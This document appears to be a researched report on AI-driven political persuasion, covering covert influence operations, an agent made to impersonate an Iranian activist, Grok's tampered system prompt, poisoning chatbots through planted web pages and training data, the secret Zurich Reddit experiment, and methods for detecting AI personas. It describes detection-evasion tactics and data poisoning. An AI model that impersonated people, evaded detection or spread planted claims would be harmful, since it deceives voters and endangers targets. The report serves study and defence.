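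Russian state media also already had an audience. Published versions of Claude's work ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast on air. When Claude flagged some claims as unverified, one user told it to drop the warnings. The MEK had television and radio outlets too, but its operation rates only Category Two because the material spread through the network's own outlets and accounts.

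Several operations produced a lot of content that reached very few people. The person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to make at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, meant for livestreams to rural viewers with limited literacy. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which got little visible engagement. Its sites also published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which showed that they were coordinated.

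Some of the reach figures are unreliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but clients could set how many artificial views each target received. Anthropic also gives conflicting accounts of testimony that Claude wrote for the UN Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

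### The operation that held conversations

The MEK operation is the clearest case of a persuasive agent being used in politics. Its operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then told it in Persian that it was now the activist, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

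There is no evidence on whether these conversations changed anyone's mind. But someone in Iran who confides in a supposed friend could be in danger even if their opinions don't change. By impersonating the activist, the operators avoided having to find an audience and win its trust.

Criminals and intelligence operatives have also used AI to hold sustained conversations with their targets. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scam then moved to Telegram, where human scammers and automated accounts used ChatGPT to press the men for money. The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Anthropic describes an operator aligned with China who knew no Arabic but tried to recruit informants in Syria, using Claude to write recruitment messages in the local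 dialect and translate the replies in real time.

Sustained AI conversation is therefore already practical, at least with some human help. Operators seem to use it on people who are individually worth a lot of effort, such as scam victims, who may hand over thousands of dollars, or informants, who may supply secrets. A single voter is worth little unless the operator can win many more.

Anthropic publishes its most notable and novel cases, so it would probably have reported more political conversations if it had seen them. But many could still have gone undetected, because private messages leave little public trace and AI companies can't monitor operators who run open-weight models themselves. Olejnik (2026) suggests in *Weaponising AI* that professionals may prefer to run their own models, and he knows of no government agency or platform that systematically identifies large AI-driven operations.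 The record is therefore decent evidence about operators who use commercial chatbots, but weak evidence about others.

### How a swarm could create a false majority

In operations so far, people have usually chosen the message and used AI to help produce it. Schroeder and colleagues forecast AI swarms that would do much more on their own, joining online communities by the thousand and creating a synthetic consensus without having to win an argument. The evidence is much better for some steps in this forecast than for others.

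Operators can already run many personas at once. In the 2025 network, one model decided what over 100 accounts should do. The MEK's operators gave their shared agent long-term memory files listing banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without someone directing each session. But people still set the goals, and no documented network has organised itself as Schroeder and colleagues foresee, with agents dividing up the work and developing their own norms.

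Operators also appear able to choose which communities to enter. The MEK network scraped over 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, politics and arrest history. Its Instagram accounts at first avoided naming the MEK to look neutral. The Malaysian platform used voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. None of this shows that the communities accepted the personas as members.

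The covert Reddit experiment showed that individual AI accounts can pass as people. Hiding thousands of them is harder, because investigators look for accounts that behave too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI accounts to vary their slang, photos and posting times. The French network's articles, by contrast, were nearly identical.

The forecast is less convincing about how a swarm would improve. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a swarm running millions of small experiments to test versions of a message, then spreading the most successful ones. But an operation can't learn which versions work on real readers if its posts get no response or if the likes come from its own bots.

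The last step is for apparent agreement to change what people believe. Schroeder and colleagues claim that peers' views sway people more than evidence does, but they cite no study for this. In the experiments on persuasive conversation, supplying facts worked best, but those experiments did not compare it with apparent consensus. Accounts of the documented operations include no measurement of whether readers came to think a view was more popular than it was.

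### Why distribution and trust are still scarce

Sceptics reply that fake personas still need people to notice and trust them. The Rybar operation illustrates this best. A single prompt produced seven posts, six of which appeared on different X accounts. One post got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The posts were not identical, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

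Posting more doesn't guarantee engagement. One Chinese unit recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told The New York Times that such operations "are harder than they sound" and that there are few good examples of success.

Operators who lack an audience often use someone else's. One Russian operation placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not seem to exist. Other operations used state broadcasters, popular Telegram channels or the contacts of a real activist. AI makes material cheaper to produce, but operators still need an outlet to distribute it.

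Schroeder and colleagues argue that campaigns such as Russia's on Twitter in 2016 were limited by the cost and slow pace of human work, and that AI can overcome these limits. This explains only part of why campaigns fall short, because the Chinese and French operations already used AI and still found few readers.

A better answer is that nobody is known to have tried the full strategy. Most of the French network's fake accounts were only a few months old when its coordinated articles appeared, and platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. A persona that spent a year as a helpful member of a parents' group might earn trust that these accounts never had. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can earn that trust cheaply before a platform removes the account. The 2025 network, which patiently promoted moderate views, came closest to testing this, but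 Anthropic did not report whether it won anyone's trust.

It is also easier to fake a majority in a small community. A few dozen personas could dominate the comments under a local news story, though they would go unnoticed on X. The operation in Argentina tried something similar by writing articles about the alleged cult leader and then faking public reactions to them. This tactic could affect a planning dispute or a local election even if it would do little in a national one.

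A swarm can silence a critic with hardly any audience and without changing anyone's opinion, because only the target has to see the abuse. The Chinese status reports describe provoking the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for his name brought up impostors. The reports also claim that some dissidents posted less or stopped posting. Hundreds of people appear to have done much of this work, and AI's share is unclear. But AI agents could take over repetitive tasks such as provoking arguments and filing complaints.

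## How could lawful campaigns and chatbot providers steer voters?

Campaigns can steer voters without fake accounts, by using AI agents to text them and by publishing material for chatbots to use. Whoever controls a chatbot can steer them more directly, because one change to its instructions can reach every user. All of this happened in 2025 and 2026, but there is little evidence on how many votes it changed.

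### Campaign bots that text voters

A growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI agents to hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The agent can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used one in his run for Congress, although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

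Some campaigns use AI to text with voters. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, a company that sells this service, has bots that introduce themselves in a sentence, ask a question, and answer replies within 30 seconds in any language. It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with roughly 50 by July 2026.

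The available results come from the sellers. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. That is close to the 0.9% of people who chatted with a political bot in the paid Meta trial. The company also says that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5–2% of everyone contacted. These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their vote, which would take a randomised trial.

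Campaign texts are short, so the bot probably loses much of the advantage AI had over debaters when it could write at length. The campaign may benefit more reliably from learning each voter's stated concerns, which it can use in later messages.

Campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks campaigns should always disclose this immediately, though he says doing so defeats the original purpose of political texting. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but AI vendors also admit that their clients prefer not to publicize their use of bots, partly because the clients don't know how voters will react. That reluctance also makes it hard to count the campaigns that use bots.

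Other texting companies worry about what a bot might say. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, points out that a chatbot can give false information and that people can goad it into saying horrific things in the candidate's voice.

### How one instruction reaches every user

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

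xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process for prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) notes. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had earlier made similar claims about South Africa, but that does not establish who changed the prompt or why.

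The change spread so quickly because all of Grok's replies on X used the same system prompt. An edit to the prompt takes effect as soon as the company deploys it, with no retraining and nothing for users to install. Steering a million conversations this way takes no more work than steering one. Post-training takes longer, but it can also change every user's answers, and it leaves no instruction that the company could publish.

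People noticed the Grok change because it showed up in conversations about baseball. An instruction that applied only to relevant questions would be harder to spot. Such an instruction barely changed opinions in the eight-week field experiment, but it would have more chances to influence users who ask about an election directly.

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected over 16 million answers. Kulp (2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. Routine updates can cause such shifts, so a change in a chatbot's answers doesn't by itself show that its provider has taken a side.

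### Writing for chatbots instead of people

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing material. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and summarise what they find, so a page published today can affect an answer today. Developers may also include the material in the text they use to train future models, but that takes much longer, and the publisher can't control whether it happens.

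Campaigns now openly try to influence what chatbots say about candidates. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, built a system that tracks what chatbots say about them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about his race. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the race would be listed there. Consultants also advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit, and some campaigns publish bullet points because chatbots seem more likely to use text in that format.

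Much of this helps voters, who would otherwise get no answer or an invented one, but it favours candidates with the staff to do it. Yamil Velez, a political scientist who co-ran the field experiment, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

Companies already pay for the same service under the name generative engine optimisation, which means making content more likely to appear in AI answers. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 firms in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025.

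Propagandists have taken up the idea too. The Pravda network copies its articles from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Leaked papers from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, set out a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. According to The Cipher Brief, the aim was to shape the information AI systems would later have about the war in Ukraine and Western support for it. The papers are good evidence that the firm intended to do this, but not that it succeeded.

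### How often planted material gets through

Published estimates range from 5% to 57% of answers, mainly because the researchers counted different things. The highest comes from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that asked three chatbots about 180 questions on international conflicts and told them to cite their sources. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers, but its definition included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency. A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing it. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found Russian sources in 9 of 60 answers about the war in Ukraine in German and French, and in 12 of 60 in Spanish and Italian.

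The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions and included in its count some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support disinformation.

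All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little, rather than a successful campaign to "groom" the models. The test was small, though, and the two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist trying to groom models would hope to succeed by filling data voids, whether or not the voids already existed.

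A larger test by the British think tank Demos used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late head of Wagner. One was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products. Five models gave 3,000 answers in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports the results:

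- 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions.
- 16.6% endorsed the claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate.

OpenAI replied that the test used a retired model that was never in the public ChatGPT, and Mistral also said that the raw model tested was different from its finished product. Both points affect how far the figures apply to ordinary users, as does the choice of questions. The topics included meat made from soldiers, which few people ask a chatbot about.

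Local contests such as the transit board race may be more practical targets because they are also data voids. A few well-placed pages could supply most of what a chatbot finds, and a candidate could legally publish them on their own website. None of these audits measured whether the chatbots' answers changed anyone's mind.

### What enters the training data

There is better evidence that large amounts of state media can shift a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open collection of training text and found that 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents closely matched state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They then further trained a small open-weight model on articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 examples, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more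 favourable to the government than the original model's.

The commercial model GPT-3.5 answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments with more control over their media when asked in the local language. The cross-country result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases substantially more often.

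People could also deliberately plant text in training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that some comments posted on public web pages would survive the filtering of training data, though later training removed more of the comments' effect in larger models than in smaller ones.

### What chatbots told voters before the midterms

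In a June 2026 poll reported by the newsletter anchorchange, 9% of voters said they had used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* is the most detailed test of what such voters might have read. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots about voting in ten states that same month, in English and Spanish.

When six chatbots were asked ordinary voting questions in English, 12% of their answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter would need. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. Across the six, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The chatbots handled false claims about election fraud much better, and none affirmed more than 4% of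 them in English.

These states were a hard test, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose many of them for recent rule changes or disputes. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that, on a set of routine questions, factual errors by ChatGPT and Google's AI search fell from 7–8% in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. But ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. A third study, by Forum AI, found an error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The three studies' questions and scoring differ too much for their figures to be combined into one error rate.

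These errors don't show that anyone meant to influence the election, since a wrong date can keep supporters of either party from voting. Errors can still affect some groups more than others, as the gap between English and Spanish shows, and a list that omits lesser-known candidates helps the better-known ones. Better signs of intent would be errors that consistently favour one side, begin when the chatbot is given a new instruction, or trace back to planted pages.

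Candidate recommendations are harder to classify. Claude at first declined to tell Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, how to vote, but when she asked for progressive sources and strategic options, it advised her to choose Karen Bass for mayor over Nithya Raman. ChatGPT also resisted advising a libertarian in Georgia, then suggested Brad Raffensperger after he told it to base its answer on the candidates' voting histories. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes several other voters who filled in their ballots this way and felt better informed.

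These voters set the goal and the AI matched candidates to it, which is closer to advice than to steering. But they relied on it for accurate information about the candidates' records and a fair comparison of them, and would probably not have noticed a slight bias. The problem extends beyond the United States. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) summarises a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that four major chatbots had recommended candidates before Brazil's elections.

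An ordinary product decision by a provider can also change what voters learn. In early February 2026, Google began replacing many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of the answers mentioned a state's official election site, but none of the links-only answers did.

### The advertising systems that could supply targeting

An operator could choose its audience using systems that companies built to sell products. Kopp (2026) describes these systems in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, written for the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group concerned with marketing to children. The systems collect signals from people's devices and behaviour, infer what they are likely to respond to, and choose who sees an advertisement. AI can then write the advertisement, adapt it during a conversation, and measure the response to improve the next round.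 The advertiser may only have to set a goal, such as a sale or a download.

What people tell chatbots about themselves, including their doubts and intentions, adds to the data available for targeting. Kopp lists seven companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, that are confirmed or likely to show advertisements in AI chats, use chats to target advertising elsewhere, or both. Some systems classify a person during the conversation without keeping a lasting profile.

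Kopp writes about commercial marketing, so this is evidence of what a campaign could use, not of what any campaign has done. The gain in persuasion may be small, since short personal profiles added little in the *Science* study. Finding people who will talk to a campaign's bot would probably help more. A campaign would also get weaker feedback than a shop, which can see who bought something. The secret ballot hides how each person voted, so the system would have to learn from substitutes such as replies, donations and sign-ups. Those may favour agents that mobilise supporters over agents that change opponents' minds.

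## Can people or software detect an AI persuader?

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit for four months from November 2024, and they say no user ever said they suspected an AI was writing. Other evidence also indicates that people rarely recognise an AI told to pass as human. Software detects differences that people miss. But AI personas are probably a small minority of accounts on a large platform, so even a fairly good detector could flag more real people than personas.

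### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum with almost 4 million users, people who post an opinion can award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider it. The researchers' withdrawn draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced each comment:

1. A model selected new posts that it could answer without knowing about recent events.
2. The system randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the AI saw only the post. In the second, it also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.
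3. The AI drafted 16 replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked that the winning reply was not harmful, and a semi-automated account posted it.

That check let through a lot of made-up identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes, besides the account that posed as a rape victim, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man" and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

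The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators told members on 26 April. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, but notes some confusion about the order of events. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists 13 accounts as still active and the others as already removed by Reddit. However, 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit said it had not known about the experiment. The company may therefore have spotted many of the accounts as fake without realising that an AI was writing for them.

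The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that disclosure would have made an important study impossible. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. They also objected that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting its ethics commission, which had authorised values-based ones. Alpert and Adams add that the team falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

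Information scientist Casey Fiesler called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The interviewee in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) argues that the team should have asked the moderators first, as researchers ask a school's administration before running a study there. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. It initially defended publication, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers then decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

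According to the withdrawn draft, 17% of the comments in the first condition won a delta, as did 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of those by the specially trained model, compared with 3% of human comments. The claim that the AI outperformed about 98% of users comes from the same data. These figures deserve little weight. The team commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because the rest were later deleted. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made. Alpert and Adams point out that some of the users who awarded deltas may have been bots themselves. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy in a forum set up for that purpose, and nobody checked whether the posters' views had changed a week later.

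The comparison between the first two conditions is more reliable because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Knowing about the poster made almost no difference, which fits the small effect of personalisation in the *Science* study.

### What the accounts wrote

The moderators released the AI comments with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them.

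| What the comment did | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|
| Disputed something the other person had said | 93% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a report | 75% |
| Agreed with or conceded something | 73% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 65% |
| Referred to the identity of the person or group addressed | 46% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 43% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 4% |

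Two thirds of the comments used at least one of the two tactics involving identity. The accounts claimed personal experience far more often than they claimed a qualification, and other users would find such stories hard to check.

In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. When they did, they relied more on personal experience than on outside sources. People agreed about as often as they disagreed. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI reversed this pattern.

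The AI and human comments probably do differ in their use of outside sources, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the human figures come from other threads and an AI model labelled all the comments. The forum's rules also require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, so the high rate of disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the differences are as large as they appear, they would show up only across hundreds of comments, because a single comment that disagrees and cites a report looks like any other on the forum.

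### Can people tell?

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had people chat with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes and then say which was the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. More time doesn't seem to solve the problem, since UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models also passed in 15-minute conversations.

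People often look for the wrong clues. Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) ran a Finnish version of the test, in which 17 of 36 judges identified the human, 16 chose the AI and 3 were undecided. Judges who went by writing style were wrong more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Questions that probed known weaknesses of language models worked better. Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, and asking about human experiences was one of the least effective approaches.

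In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked in group chats with human and AI teammates, and were asked afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI. They identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also mistook 28% of the human ones for AI.

Some studies find better detection. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, cite a game with over 1.5 million players, who correctly identified bots 60% of the time after two minutes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of those whose adviser was an AI recognised it, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought theirs was an AI. With equal numbers of each, people would be right about 70% of the time but would wrongly suspect about half of the humans. Listeners in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified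 voice conversations correctly 73% of the time, so AI may still be easier to detect in speech.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether people would notice an AI impersonating someone they know, as the MEK's agent did with an activist's contacts. They built a system that imitated a member of their team using ten years of private messages. Friends and colleagues who chatted with both the real person and the AI correctly identified which was which in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to show whether they could tell the difference or were guessing.

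People are also poor at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written personal profiles 50–52% of the time. It also summarises other work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages in a study that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews. But people who write with language models every day can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, so a few such members on a forum might recognise AI-written posts that its average user would miss.

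Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, conclude from 1,054 people's ratings of news text that people cannot tell AI-written text from human-written text. Their study is weaker evidence than it appears, because about 98% of the items were AI-written and only around 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human-written ones.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people fail to detect AI partly because they make little use of the clues in its text. In two series of tests, 3,824 people saw pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by an AI, and tried to tell them apart. They did better than chance, but worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 was also a much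 better judge than people were.

### Classifying the text

A text classifier is a program that learns from examples of human and AI writing and scores new text. The operator chooses the score above which text counts as AI-written. The classifier needs a reasonable amount of text, recent examples from the models in use, and testing on the kind of writing it will be used on.

A classifier's accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Loth and colleagues note that classifiers trained on one generation of models quickly get worse on the next. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied a well-known detector to Reddit comments and found it reliable for only one model, GPT-4o. The 92.5% accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' experiment came from pairs in which one answer was always AI-written, and a platform has no such guarantee.

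The choice of threshold can also determine the result. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) counts the 30% of comments with the least human-looking scores as AI-assisted. That may be reasonable for comparing two groups of comments, but it can't show how many people used AI, because it would label 30% of the comments in any sample as AI-assisted.

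### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In one common design, a secret key determines which words are favoured at each step, about half of the possible next words, and the model is more likely to choose a favoured word when several would fit. Someone with the key can then check whether favoured words make up more of a text than the roughly half expected without the watermark.

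Short texts are harder to test reliably. A 200-word comment would have 66% favoured words by chance less than once in 100,000 comments, but a 50-word reply would reach that percentage about once in 60 replies. That would produce far too many false positives on a platform that carries millions of replies. The typical Zurich comment had 226 words, but many social media posts are much shorter.

Watermarks also depend on the developer's cooperation, and a developer can't enforce one on an open-weight model that someone else runs. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, although finding one is good evidence of AI writing.

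Provenance records attach information about where content came from instead of hiding a pattern in it. Loth and colleagues favour standards such as C2PA, which adds a cryptographically signed history when someone creates a file. This works only if the tools that make content write the record, platforms preserve it and readers' software checks it. Text is difficult because people constantly copy it without the file it came from. As long as most honest posts have no record, a missing record is no reason for suspicion.

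Platforms could verify the account holder instead of trying to detect AI. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but warn that millions of people lack formal ID, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that people can hijack verified accounts. A verified person can also post whatever an AI writes for them.

### Accounts and coordination

Platforms can also examine the account rather than the writing. Useful signals include when it was created, when it posts, which devices and networks it uses, and whom it interacts with. Most of this data is available only to the platform. Reddit's removal of 21 of the Zurich accounts suggests that such signals can expose AI accounts that readers don't suspect, although it isn't clear which ones Reddit used. Reputation didn't help identify the accounts, because they had earned over 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of standing.

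A test for coordination checks whether a group of accounts behaves more alike than independent people would. It needs data on many accounts at once and a good estimate of how alike unconnected people normally are. Suppose one user in 1,000 shares a given obscure article. If users act independently, the chance that a particular user shares the same three such articles as another is one in a billion. But two people who subscribe to the same newsletter don't act independently and might easily share all three. Members of fan clubs, churches and genuine protest movements really do coordinate, so the test can flag them too.

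AI personas could evade older versions of these tests by varying their language and timing, so Schroeder and colleagues propose watching for groups of accounts whose opinions shift together, even if their words differ. This method would still miss a persona that works alone, such as the fake activist in the MEK operation. The Zurich accounts would also have been hard to link through shared conversations, since they spread their 1,532 comments over 1,515 threads.

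Coordination tests have an important advantage over text classifiers because they look for the hidden common control that makes a network of personas deceptive, whether a person or a machine does the writing.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are AI personas. Its detector catches 90% of the personas and wrongly flags 2% of real users. It will flag 9,000 personas and 19,800 of the 990,000 real users, so only 31% of its 28,800 flags will be correct.

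In general, if a share *p* of accounts are personas, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| The detector catches every persona | 10,000 | 19,800 | 34% |
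| It wrongly flags 0.2% of real users | 9,000 | 1,980 | 82% |
| Only 0.1% of accounts are personas | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| A second test checks every flagged account | 8,100 | 396 | 95% |

Making fewer mistakes about real users helps far more than catching more personas, which makes little difference. The last row assumes a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. The same writers would probably fool two text classifiers, so a platform would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as text and account behaviour. Even then, the second test misses 900 of the personas that the first one caught.

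A 2% error rate is plausible. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts, although a few of those may have been AI-written. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other people's, so false flags may affect autistic people more often. People make this kind of mistake too. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) finds that a Reddit community devoted to spotting AI content leans towards calling real content fake.

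A flag that is right 31% of the time justifies investigating an account but is weak grounds for banning it. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to make false accusations deliberately, because calling someone a bot is an easy way to discredit them.

### Why AI writing is not the same as deception

Even a perfect classifier of AI-written text would not show whether a poster was deceiving readers. Many honest people now use AI to translate their posts, fix their grammar or turn rough notes into paragraphs. The classifier would flag an immigrant who had ChatGPT polish a sincere complaint about local buses and posted it under a real identity. It would not flag the 2016 posts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose employees wrote the text themselves but lied about who they were.

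Undisclosed AI writing can itself be deceptive when people have good reason to expect a human author. Members of r/ChangeMyView had good reason, because the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. But much of what they objected to was the invented rape survivor and the secret profiling, which would have been wrong even if a researcher had written every word. To establish deception, an investigator usually has to find out who controls an account, whether the claims about who is posting are true, and whether someone is hiding an interest in the content.

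Detecting AI doesn't help when an assistant covertly persuades its users, because they already know they are talking to an AI but can't see the operator's instruction. Participants in the eight-week field experiment rated the steered assistant as only slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and a text classifier would have given both the same label.

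## Who can monitor persuasive AI, and what can they see?

Nobody can see a whole campaign. An AI developer sees what an operator asks for but usually not where the output goes, and a social platform sees the accounts but not the plan behind them. If an operator runs an open-weight model, the developer sees nothing. Closer monitoring is possible in most places, but it would mean reading many innocent people's political conversations.

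| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see | Privacy cost of looking closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts, uploaded files and any conversation its model conducts | Who reads the output, and work done with other models | Staff and software read users' private chats |
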